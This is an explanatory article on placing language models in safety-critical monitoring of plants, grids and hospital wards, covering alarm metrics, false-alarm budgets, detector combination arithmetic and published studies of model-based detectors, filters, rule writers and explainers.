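# Language Models in Safety-Critical Monitoring: False Alarms, Missed Deviations and Delay

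## How monitoring systems raise alarms and what a language model could add

Chemical plants, power grids and hospitals constantly monitor patients and equipment whose failure could kill people. Sensors send readings, together called telemetry, continuously or at intervals. A deviation is a real departure from normal operation or health that someone should act on. Monitoring software has to raise an alarm for each deviation and at no other time. Much of this software consists of deterministic detectors, which are fixed rules or calculations that always give the same output for the same readings.

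Rules of this kind work on numbers and on/off signals. Over the past few years, engineers and clinicians have started to try large language models alongside them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. This ability also lets it answer questions, summarise a logbook or suggest why a pump has stopped. Whether it belongs in a safety-critical system depends partly on the quality of the existing alarms, many of which are poor.

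### One reading, from sensor to response

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor that normally runs at 3.0 bar. If the valve that vents the hydrogen starts to stick, the pressure climbs. An automatic controller, which recalculates its output once a minute, commands the valve to open wider, but it cannot. The pressure reading then crosses an alarm limit, and a message appears on the operator's screen while there is still time to open another outlet for the gas. If nobody acts and the pressure reaches 4.00 bar, an interlock (an automatic protective rule) shuts off the heating and commands the gas outlets to open fully. At 4.35 bar, another interlock restricts the feed and stops the plant.

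On a power grid, the reading might be the current in a transmission line. If lightning strikes a neighbouring line, a protective relay detects the surge and opens that line's circuit breakers within a fraction of a second, and the power shifts onto the remaining lines. Suppose one of them, rated for 1,000 amperes, now carries 1,100. Software in the control centre compares the reading with the rating and raises an alarm. A line can usually carry a modest overload for some minutes before it overheats and sags, so an operator has time to turn one power station down and another up.

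*Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* (Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues, 2025) uses a year of data from 1,529 patients on two wards of a Dutch university hospital. A wearable device recorded heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure every minute, and staff could see the values live. An algorithm combined each minute's values into an index of how far the patient was from normal, and the researchers counted a minute as alarming when the index reached 3. That happened in 51,842 of about ten million minutes, or roughly six minutes per patient per day. Staff decided how to respond, for example with an unplanned change of medication or a consultation.

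### Protection, alarms and advice

These examples involve three layers. Automatic protection, such as the relay and the interlocks, trips equipment without human action. Alarms require a person to act. Advice, such as a trend chart or a list of likely causes, informs a person but requires no response. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes alarms from information quite strictly. Under the principles in its *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation escalates. That time has to fit within the process safety time, which is the interval between the start of a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts.

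Engineers keep protection independent of the other layers so that one fault cannot disable every layer. In the OperAItor plant, for example, a faulty pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so a controller that holds the displayed pressure at 3.0 bar keeps the actual pressure near 4.2 bar, and an alarm that relies on the same sensor does not sound. The interlock still trips because it uses a separate measurement. After the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, HSE took the view that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to a control-system alarm, a principle that Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reproduces. Vyas and Mercangöz apply the same principle to their language model, which cannot change a trip limit or override an interlock.

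Hospital wards mostly lack the automatic protective layer, so a deviation that the monitor misses usually goes untreated until a nurse or doctor happens to notice it. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports an exception, an intensive-care patient whose implanted device ended 334 episodes of a dangerous heart rhythm by itself.

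### Three common rules

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a Chinese power plant where an alarm went off whenever the spread between 54 temperature sensors exceeded 8.0 °C. The spread hovered near the limit, and measurement noise pushed it back and forth across the limit 105 times in one hour. None of those alarms lasted more than two seconds.

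Hysteresis is the usual remedy for this chattering. The alarm switches on when the reading reaches a limit L, and switches off only when the reading has fallen below L − h, where h is a margin that the engineer chooses. With L = 8.0 and h = 0.5, the alarm clears below 7.5:

| Reading (°C) | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | off | on | off | on | off | on | off |
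| With hysteresis | off | on | on | on | on | on | off |

The fixed limit produces three alarms from these readings, while the rule with hysteresis produces one. With hysteresis, however, the alarm stays lit for a while after the reading falls back under the limit, and no new alarm sounds if the reading exceeds the limit again during that time.

Unlike those two rules, the three-sigma rule accounts for how much a reading normally varies. An engineer collects readings from normal operation and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of their spread. Each new reading x gets a z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, and the alarm goes off when z is above 3 or below −3. If reactor pressure averages 3.00 bar with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, a reading of 3.12 bar has a z-score of 2.4 and does not set off the alarm, while a reading of 3.17 bar has a z-score of 3.4 and does.

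The number of false triggers from a three-sigma limit depends on how often the sensor reports. If normal readings follow the bell curve, about 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, which is about 230 false triggers a day for a sensor that reports once a second. Real readings also stray from the bell curve, often in ways that produce more false triggers. Vyas and Mercangöz use a specialist detector, meaning a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to one monitoring task, which learned how 42 signals vary together from 3,040 samples of normal operation. For one of its two measures of abnormality, the 99% limit was 42.1 when calculated from bell-curve theory but 67.9 when estimated from the normal data, so the theoretical limit would have flagged ordinary disturbances far too often. Their detector also waits for three abnormal samples in a row, half a minute apart, before it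 confirms a fault, which suppresses brief noise but delays confirmation by a minute.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Judging any detector starts with a table of four counts. Suppose a detector monitors 1,000 separate hours, and a later check of the records finds a deviation in 20 of those hours.

| | Deviation present | No deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 40 |
| No alarm | 2 | 940 |

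The 40 are false alarms: alarms with no deviation behind them. The 2 are misses, and a miss includes any deviation for which the alarm came too late to act on. Four measures follow from the table:

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real deviations that the detector catches: 18 out of 20, or 90%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real: 18 out of 58, or 31%.
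- The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that the detector wrongly flags: 40 out of 980, or about 4%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 0.46.

The same detector therefore has a false-positive rate of 4%, but 69% of its alarms are false because deviations are rare. If only 2 hours in 1,000 held a deviation and the detector's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 4%. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 98% of the hours in the table. F1 avoids that problem but gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, which few hospitals or refineries would accept.

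Published figures need to be read carefully for the same reason. Drew and colleagues give a "false positive rate" of 88.8% for heart-rhythm alarms, but they divided false alarms by all the alarms they checked, so the number is one minus precision. They checked only moments when an alarm had gone off, so their figures can't be used to work out how many deviations the monitors missed.

### How existing alarms perform

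In one of the most thorough studies of hospital alarms, Drew and colleagues stored every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days in 2013 and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Trained nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the stored traces and found that 11,251 (89%) were false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, the most lethal rhythm, to 97% for a slow rhythm that the monitors often inferred from weak signals. One patient with unusually low-amplitude heartbeats in some of the electrical leads accounted for 45% of all the alarms checked, so the overall false-alarm rate depends heavily on that patient.

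Even correct alarms were often of little use. Excluding the patient with the implanted device, 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, were correct, but only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute on a unit where the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms.

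Newer studies report similar results. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026), funded by the monitoring company Biofourmis, covers 526 acutely ill patients who received hospital care at home. Only 7% of alarms from fixed limits on heart rate, breathing rate and falls identified an event that changed the patient's care. The figure was 25% for a standard score that adds up several vital signs and 18% for a machine-learning detector. Prediction does not necessarily help either. In *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, a commercial algorithm that forecasts low blood pressure produced more than 41 alarms an hour, and a high proportion of them were not followed by an event.

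Staff pay less attention to alarms when many are false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 staff in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response.

In industry the more visible problem is the alarm flood, in which one fault spreads through connected equipment and sets off alarms faster than anyone can read them. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a trade body, recommends an average of no more than 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares that guideline with typical figures of 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. Wang and colleagues counted an average of 119 alarms every ten minutes over a month at one 300-megawatt generating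 unit, with a peak of 342. They note that two operators received 275 alarms in under eleven minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds, before the Milford Haven explosion. They also cite an estimate of up to 20 alarms a second at a Hydro-Québec grid control centre during a thunderstorm.

Not every control room is like this. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes a study of 37 operator consoles that averaged only 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. Ordinary maintenance also often improves bad systems. The ship inspection body Lloyd's Register analysed 40 million alarm events on 11 vessels and found that the ten most frequent alarms made up almost 39% of the load on average (*How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue*, 2025). Riviera's *Lloyd's Register alarm overload undermines ship safety* reports that the crew of one cruise ship cut alarms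 by almost half in six months by replacing faulty sensors, correcting valve installations and tuning existing systems. Anyone who proposes a language model to reduce alarms should first show that this cheaper work has been done.

### How a language model takes in telemetry

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that the software converts into numerical codes. A pressure of 3.17 bar may reach the model as "3", "." and "17". The model has to infer from context that these form one quantity and that 3.17 bar is high for this reactor.

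Data volume is a harder constraint. The generating unit that Wang and colleagues studied measures 24,079 variables every 0.2 seconds. That is about 7 million values a minute, or more than 20 million tokens at three tokens per value. Another program has to reduce this data before a language model can use it. A ward patient produces far less data, since four vital signs recorded every minute add up to fewer than 6,000 values a day.

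One way to shrink the data stream is to summarise it, for example as an average and a trend for each signal. The model then has no access to whatever the summary leaves out, such as a two-second spike within a ten-minute average. Another way is to draw a chart, which many current models accept as an image. The chart preserves the shape of a slow drift but may not preserve exact values. A third way is a tool call, in which the model writes a request, such as one for the last hour of reactor pressure or the z-score of the latest reading, and an ordinary program runs it and returns the result. The arithmetic is then reliable, but the result is useful only if the model requested the right data or calculation.

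Vyas and Mercangöz mostly give the model summaries. Their software supplies the active alarms, the signals that contribute most to the abnormality, recent trends and an estimate of the time left before a limit. It calculates this estimate by dividing the remaining margin by the rate of change, so at 3.4 bar and rising by 0.05 bar a minute, the reactor is 12 minutes from its 4.00-bar interlock. The software also looks up related equipment and permitted actions in a database of plant knowledge, and passes on only the entries close to the suspected fault.

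The model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "alarm" has a probability of 0.9 and "normal" 0.1, about one in ten identical requests will come back "normal". Operators can set the randomness, or temperature, to zero so that the software always picks the likeliest token, as Vyas and Mercangöz did for the open models in their tests. That makes answers more repeatable, but the likeliest token can still be wrong.

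### Why operators are interested

The main advantage of a language model is that it can use text such as maintenance logs, operating manuals and shift notes, which a fixed alarm limit cannot. A log might record, for example, that a pressure sensor has read low since Tuesday. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* describes INALO, a hospital research project that aims to combine monitoring data, alarm logs and medical records to suggest alarm limits for each patient. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal from September 2026, would have AI compare clinicians' notes with vital signs and flag patients for whom the two disagree.

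Missing context caused problems for the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied. The monitors had a setting for patients with pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of those patients. Without it, the monitor could mistake paced heartbeats for an abnormal rhythm and raise a false alarm. A language model with access to the patient's record could point out the pacemaker, but so could a simple rule if the hospital records pacemakers in a coded field. The model has an advantage only when that information is in free text, and how often that happens will vary by site.

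There is still little direct evidence of benefit. In the OperAItor tests, a specialist detector found the faults and a language model proposed responses. With no intervention, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, and a check on each proposal, between 5 and 8 did. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, there were 13 stops when its proposals went unchecked, 7 when deterministic rules screened them, and 15 when a second call to the same model screened them. All four models are small and much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The simulation also paused while they worked, so the results don't show the effect of slow answers.

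Written records can mislead as well. If a technician replaces the faulty pressure sensor but forgets to close the log entry, a model that relies on the log may dismiss a real rise in pressure as a sensor fault. Instruments can also give false readings. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. A model that received only the control system's data would have had the same false reading as the operators.

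## Choosing the model's job in the monitoring loop

In the OperAItor tests, the language model proposed responses to faults that a specialist detector had already found. Other designs put the model earlier or later in the chain from sensor to response, and its position largely determines how much harm a bad answer can do. Most proposals give it one of five jobs:

- A primary detector reads the telemetry and decides whether to raise an alarm.
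- An alarm filter decides which alarms from another detector reach people, as in COMPOSER-LLM, a hospital system whose language model checks uncertain sepsis predictions against the patient's notes.
- A combiner takes the outputs of several tools and produces one verdict.
- An explainer suggests a cause once an alarm has reached staff.
- A rule writer drafts detection rules, which engineers check offline and then run without the model.

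The same failure has very different effects in each job:

| Job | Wrong answer | Late answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary detector | A deviation continues until automatic protection trips or, on a ward, until somebody notices; or staff respond to a false alarm | Staff have less time to act before harm occurs | Nobody is watching the plant or patient |
| Alarm filter | Staff never see a real alarm, or a false one still gets through | Real alarms wait along with false ones | All alarms get through or none do, depending on the default |
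| Combiner | Staff act on a wrong verdict even though one of the tools was right | Staff wait, or act on the separate outputs | Staff compare the outputs themselves |
| Explainer | Staff may treat the wrong fault | Staff start without it, and may have to change course | Staff diagnose the alarm as they do now |
| Rule writer | A bad rule repeats its error until somebody corrects it | An engineering project takes longer | The existing rules stay in force |

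If a model used as the primary detector stops responding, the failure is especially dangerous because the lack of alarms looks like normal operation. A separate deterministic check therefore has to raise an alarm when this happens.

When the model filters alarms, engineers choose what happens during an outage. If the software holds every alarm until the model approves it, an outage silences them all. If it releases any alarm that the model has not rejected within, say, ten seconds, an outage only brings back the false alarms that the model would have removed. Only the second option is defensible for a safety alarm. An even safer design would show every alarm immediately and let the model lower an alarm's priority afterwards, so that a slow response would not delay it.

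Combiners can also be less accurate than a good tool used alone. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) found that, in a simulated chemical plant, language models that received a specialist detector's diagnosis were right 77.4% of the time, while the detector alone was right 83.3% of the time.

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in six other countries write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in systems that control physical equipment, because AI may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. That would rule out using a model as the primary detector for safety alarms, and arguably as a filter too, since suppressing an alarm is a safety decision. The guidance is voluntary and rests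 on general reasoning rather than test results, so a strong trial could justify an exception. The agencies also warn that people who rely heavily on AI can miss whatever it misses. A model meant only to advise can become the primary detector in practice if operators stop watching their own screens.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

A site that adds a model usually keeps its existing rule, so the two should be evaluated as a pair. Suppose the two detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of real deviations and wrongly flag shares f₁ and f₂ of normal cases. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one does not change the chance of an error by the other.

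If either detector may raise the alarm, a deviation escapes only when both miss it:

- misses = m₁ × m₂
- false-positive rate = f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂

If both must agree, as when one filters the other's alarms, the formulas swap:

- misses = m₁ + m₂ − m₁ × m₂
- false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

When the rates are small, the subtracted products hardly matter, so one kind of error multiplies and the other roughly adds.

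Take a rule that misses 2% of deviations and flags 10% of normal cases, and a filter that wrongly rejects 10% of real alarms and passes 20% of false ones. The rule catches 98% of deviations and the filter discards a tenth of those, or 9.8%, which brings total misses to 11.8%. Of the 10% of normal cases that the rule flags, a fifth get past the filter, or 2%. If the model had the same error rates as a detector in its own right, the options would compare as follows:

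| | Deviations missed | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 2% | 10% |
| Model alone | 10% | 20% |
| Either may raise the alarm | 0.2% | 28% |
| Both must agree | 11.8% | 2% |

Over 10,000 hours, 200 of which contain a deviation, the rule alone would miss 4 deviations and raise 980 false alarms. With the filter, the system would miss about 24 and raise 196. The filter would therefore remove about 40 false alarms for each additional deviation missed. F1 is a poor basis for this choice because it would more than double, from 0.28 to 0.62, even though misses would rise sixfold.

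The filter could still make people safer if false alarms are causing staff to ignore real ones. Staff would receive nine-tenths as many real alarms, so the share they act on would have to rise by more than a ninth to make up for the loss. If nurses now respond properly to 80% of real alarms, they would need to respond properly to more than 89% after the change. Measuring whether they do requires a trial rather than a test on recorded data.

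### Why errors often coincide

The filter calculation is exact if developers measured the filter's error rates on the alarms this rule raises. Often they have rates from a general test set instead, and multiplying those assumes independence. This assumption tends to fail for three reasons.

The rule and the language model may share an input. If both depend on the OperAItor plant's faulty pressure sensor, both will miss the same rise in pressure. Some cases, such as a slow drift hidden in noise, are also hard for any detector. The rule's false alarms are the normal cases that look most like deviations, so a filter that passes 20% of ordinary normal readings might pass 60% of them. The pair would then flag 6% of normal cases rather than 2%. Similarly, if either detector can raise the alarm but the model misses half of the deviations that the rule misses, the pair misses 1% of deviations rather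 than 0.2%.

Dependence between two detectors mostly affects how much combining them reduces one type of error, and hardly changes how much it increases the other. Suppose the 10% and 20% in the example are the model's rates over all cases. If both detectors must agree to raise an alarm, the miss rate will be between 10% and 12% however their errors overlap, but the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. If either detector can raise the alarm, the false-positive rate will be between 20% and 30%, while the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. In the worst case, the second detector increases one error rate by the full amount and doesn't reduce the other.

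### Models that write detection rules

One reason to have a model write rules is that its direct answers can vary between runs. In *Argos*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier system called SigLLM, in which a language model reads the measurements itself. They ran it ten times on one series of server measurements containing three anomalies. No two runs gave the same answer, and a majority vote would have found none of the anomalies. SigLLM used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of current ones. But repeatability is a concern for any model that picks its words at random.

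Argos uses a model only during development. GPT-4o receives stretches of labelled past data, describes a pattern in words and writes a short Python program, or rule, to detect it. In further calls, the model repairs code that will not run and revises any rule that does worse than its predecessor on separate validation data. Argos compares several candidate rules in each round. The finished rules then run as deterministic detectors.

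The checking is essential. On a dataset of measurements from internet companies, 4.8% of the model's unchecked programs had syntax errors, and the rest had an average F1 of 0.129, compared with 0.819 for the best conventional machine-learning detector. Some of the better rules were simple. For one series, GPT-4o wrote the three-sigma rule. For another, in which the anomalies were lasting shifts to a higher level, it wrote a rule that compared each reading with recent averages. That rule reached an F1 of 0.91, while a handwritten rule reached 0.43 with the best of three thresholds.

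Gu and colleagues also combined the rules with an existing detector in both of the ways described above. Rules that the model developed from the detector's misses could only add alarms, and rules that it developed from the detector's false alarms could only cancel them:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Existing detector | 88.7% | 78.9% |
| With rules that add alarms | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| With rules that cancel alarms | 99.7% | 78.5% |
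| With both | 95.1% | 85.9% |

The trade-off here is much smaller than in the worked example, which suggests that well-targeted rules can improve one measure without badly damaging the other. But on a second dataset, the cancelling rules cut recall from 72.6% to 69.7%. The figures are also the best of five training runs, and the scoring counts an anomaly as detected even if the alarm comes near its end. A plant would need to know how a typical run performs and how long the alarm takes to come.

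*CodeAD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to the text logs of large computer systems. The software prompts a model with five normal and five abnormal stretches of log that have similar wording, and the model writes a program to tell them apart. The software tests the program on those ten examples and then on the rest of the training data. If the program fails, for instance because it relies on one network address, the software sends it back to the model for revision. With GPT-5-mini, writing a full set of rules cost about $4 per dataset.

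On logs from a supercomputer called Thunderbird, CodeAD's rules had a precision of 99.3% and a recall of 77.5%, while a three-sigma detector had a precision of 19.6% and a recall of 95.1%. CodeAD therefore raised almost no false alarms but missed 22.5% of the anomalies, compared with 4.9% for the three-sigma detector. This is partly because CodeAD treats any stretch of log that matches none of its rules as normal. That default is reasonable in a data centre where most oddities are harmless, but in a refinery an unmatched pattern may be a good reason to call an operator. Engineers could easily reverse the default, but they would have to measure how many false alarms that added.

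Both methods need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect. Computer systems fail often enough to supply them, but a well-run plant may have no recorded example of its most dangerous fault.

### From a safety standard to a rule

Written standards offer another source of rules. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, gave a language model, which they do not name, the task of interpreting ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The result was a condition that a robot arm must meet when it works near people:

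d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b

Here d is the distance between person and robot, v is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T is the time from camera image to stop signal, and b is the robot's braking distance. While the robot works, a vision model locates people and ordinary code checks the condition. If v is 3 metres a second, T is 0.058 seconds and b is 0.2 metres, the robot must stop when a person comes within about 0.47 metres.

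An engineer can check a rule like this before anyone relies on it, whereas a primary detector offers no comparable formula to check. In this rule, the term v × T covers movement only up to the stop signal. If the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to halt, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers another 0.48 metres, but the braking term allows only 0.1 metres.

The tests covered timing and hardware. Over 10,000 cycles, the slowest response took 58 milliseconds. The system runs on two identical computers that monitor each other, so that one can continue if the other fails. It detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds. It took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault because the designers set that delay to avoid reacting to brief glitches. The tests did not check whether the model interpreted the standard correctly, which Huang and colleagues leave to engineering verification. They do not claim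 full certification.

### Models that explain alarms

A language model used as an explainer leaves detection to other software. In *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas describe a system that checks industrial readings against physical rules, such as that a tank's level should change in line with its inflow, or that opening a valve should increase the flow. The software scores how badly the readings break each rule, looks back over the last 30 readings and tracks how long each violation lasts. GPT-5-mini then receives a summary of the broken rules and must cite them by number in its explanation.

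The researchers ran the system with and without the language model on data from staged attacks on an industrial test rig. Detection was almost the same in both cases: F1 was 0.309 with the model and 0.310 without it, and the system caught 65.5% of attacks either way. When they removed the part that tracks violations over time, it caught none. The system's detection performance therefore comes entirely from the rules and that tracking. The system raised 20 false alarms across five test files, while a standard statistical detector raised more than 300. But it caught as few as 35% of the attacks in a single file, and its average delay ranged from 33 to 149 readings.

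It is less clear whether the explanations help, because Kampourakis and colleagues assessed them only qualitatively. In their published example, the model cites two broken rules (flow does not match tank level, and a valve's state does not match its effect) and suggests a possible attack on the control system. A stuck valve could break the same rules. The citations let an operator trace the evidence, but the inferred cause may still be wrong. Each call to the model took one or two seconds, quick enough for many slow processes. However, the software waited at least 60 readings between calls, so during an alarm flood most alarms would come without an explanation.

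### A model that runs when the rules find nothing

An earlier system from the same team gave the model a part in detection, and the team reported no false alarms. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) uses recorded data from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant. A digital twin, which is a software replica of the plant, replays the data in 30-second windows and calculates features such as trends and how often a valve switches. Four deterministic rules each check for one type of attack: a falsified tank level, a valve that an attacker forces open and shut, frozen sensors, or a slow drift in a reading.

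The software calls the language model only when none of these rules matches. The model's answer must follow a fixed format and pass a check for physical plausibility. A majority vote over neighbouring windows then smooths the result. The system detected all four attacks within one window of their start and raised no false alarms in a run of about 1,400 readings.

The model can't be the reason there were zero false alarms. Either detector may raise the alarm, and the model runs only after the rules have found nothing, so it can add alarms but never cancel one. Without the model, the count would still have been zero. At most, the result shows that the checks and the smoothing removed any false alarms the model raised.

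The model might still have helped to catch the attacks, but Kampourakis and colleagues report no run without it. The available evidence suggests that it added little. Two quite different models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, produced identical final results because the rules and smoothing overrode any differences. The researchers themselves write that the model is not the main driver of detection. They had tuned the rules to this plant and validated them only on these four attacks. Both models are weak by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might catch attacks that the rules miss, but an experiment with only these four attacks would be unlikely to show that.

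The run was also short. Attacks take up 200 of the 1,400 readings, and the other 1,200 cover about 20 minutes of normal operation at SWaT's rate of one reading a second. A detector that averaged one false alarm an hour would have roughly a 70% chance of raising none in that time. In a longer run of 10,000 readings, just under three hours, the system raised alarms in two more periods, which the researchers inspected and judged to be real abnormal behaviour. The statistical detector used for comparison flagged 273 normal windows, but it had no rules tailored to the plant, so the gap is better evidence of the value of those rules than of the language model's.

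Anyone who proposes a model for detection or filtering should also report a run with the same data and rules but the model switched off, which this study lacks. For a filter, they should list each real alarm the model suppressed and give the number of false alarms it removed.

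## Setting limits on false alarms, misses and delay

If a filter removes 40 false alarms for each extra miss, its value depends on how many alarms staff can handle, how much harm a miss does and how quickly the harm follows. A site should quantify all three before it tests any model, because most detectors have an adjustable threshold, and someone who adjusts it after seeing the results can make almost any detector look good on some measure.

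Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 conventional detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop, and fixed the permitted false-alarm rate before seeing any results. Blakely set no minimum detection rate because it would have been chosen after the results were known. A plant or hospital does need a minimum, which it can set in advance based on the harm a miss would cause.

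### The alarm budget

An alarm budget is the number of false alarms per day or shift that the staff can handle. Industry usually starts from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, the trade-body guide behind the figure of 144 alarms a day. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their targets together. An average of 144 alarms a day is one every ten minutes, which leaves an operator time to assess a problem, act and see the reading recover. Each operator should also receive no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. The system should spend less than 1% of the time in flood, which begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most that one person can manage over the long term.

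These targets cover all alarms, real and false, from every system the operator watches. If the existing system produces 130 alarms a day, a new detector can add at most 14, and some of those should be real. The targets come from large plants with central control rooms, so smaller sites need to adjust them.

To convert the budget into a false-positive rate, divide the false alarms allowed per day by the number of decisions the detectors make per day. Blakely's data had one reading every 30 seconds, so a detector that judges each reading makes 2,880 decisions a day. At ten minutes of operator time per alarm, the load is as follows:

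| False-positive rate | False alarms a day, one detector | Operator time | False alarms a day, 50 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 4.8 hours | 1,440 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 29 minutes | 144 |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 3 minutes | 14 |

One detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate is probably tolerable. But if a plant gave each of 50 pumps its own detector at that rate, false alarms alone would use up the operator's whole alarm allowance.

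The figures in the table are upper limits because several false positives in a row may reach the operator as a single alarm. A language model that checks the plant every ten minutes makes 144 decisions a day, so a 1% false-positive rate would mean only one or two false alarms a day. However, up to ten minutes could pass between the start of a deviation and the next check.

The budget should limit false alarms in the busiest ten minutes as well as in total. Twenty-nine false alarms spread over a day are a nuisance, but if they all come in the twenty minutes after a start-up, they create a flood when the operator most needs the real alarms.

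A hospital can base its limit on false alarms on how much time staff have to check them. Suppose a nurse can spare 30 minutes of a 12-hour shift for false alarms and each takes three minutes to check. The limit is then ten false alarms per shift. If the nurse has six patients and a detector judges each of them once a minute, it makes 4,320 decisions per shift, so its false-positive rate must stay below about 0.23%.

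Researchers often report a percentage reduction in false alarms instead, which doesn't show whether the remaining alarms fit the budget. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM for multivariate healthcare* reports a simulation in which a neural network had a false-alarm rate 38.4% lower than fixed limits did, with a recall of 84.6%. The simulation did not model workload per shift. Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and a 38.4% cut would still leave 115.

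### How rare deviations affect precision

Even a detector that stays within its budget can have low precision if deviations are rare. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of cases that contain a deviation, then:

precision = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a detector classifies 30-second windows with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and one window in 10,000 contains a deviation. In a million windows, it catches 95 of the 100 deviations and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 windows. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, so its precision is under 1%.

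Better recall would hardly help, because precision would still be just under 1% even if the detector caught every deviation. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm every three or four days.

An alarm filter has an easier task because it receives only cases that another detector has already flagged. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored hours, 18 of the 58 alarms were real. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on those alarms would have a precision of about 98%. Its false-positive rate would probably be worse than 1% on these harder cases, but even a 20% rate would give a precision of 68%. The remaining problem is that the filter would discard 5% of the real alarms.

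Precision also depends on which alarms count as correct. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes an older observational study of 2,942 intensive-care alarms over 298 monitored hours. Of the alarms, 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were true and significant. Precision was therefore 14% if all true alarms count, but 8% if only the significant ones do. Testers should settle this definition before anyone labels the data, because the choice can nearly double a detector's apparent precision.

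### Working out how many misses are tolerable

The allowed miss rate depends on how severe the harm is and what else would prevent it. Process engineers calculate it with layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often each cause of an accident arises and multiply that by the probability that all the protective layers fail. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) applies the method to a petrol tank that overflows while a ship is filling it. The 2005 explosion at Buncefield in England followed a similar overflow, though that tank was being filled from a pipeline.

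The site in the example fills a tank 50 times a year. Staff select the wrong tank once in 200 fillings, or 0.25 times a year. For an overflow to end in a large explosion, the weather must be calm (a probability of 0.03) and the vapour must ignite (0.8). Three layers also have to fail: a high-level alarm in the control room, a separate check by an operator in the field and an automatic trip. Each fails one time in ten. The expected frequency of an explosion from this cause is therefore:

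0.25 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006 a year

Four other causes, including a stuck level gauge, bring the total to about 22 explosions per million years. Because an explosion could kill people outside the site, Chambers sets the target at one per ten million years. Meeting that target requires a further layer of protection that fails on at most 0.46% of demands, or about one in 220. An analyst who considered only the worst cause would have allowed 1.67%, more than three times the acceptable rate. Chambers warns other sites not to reuse the example's figures.

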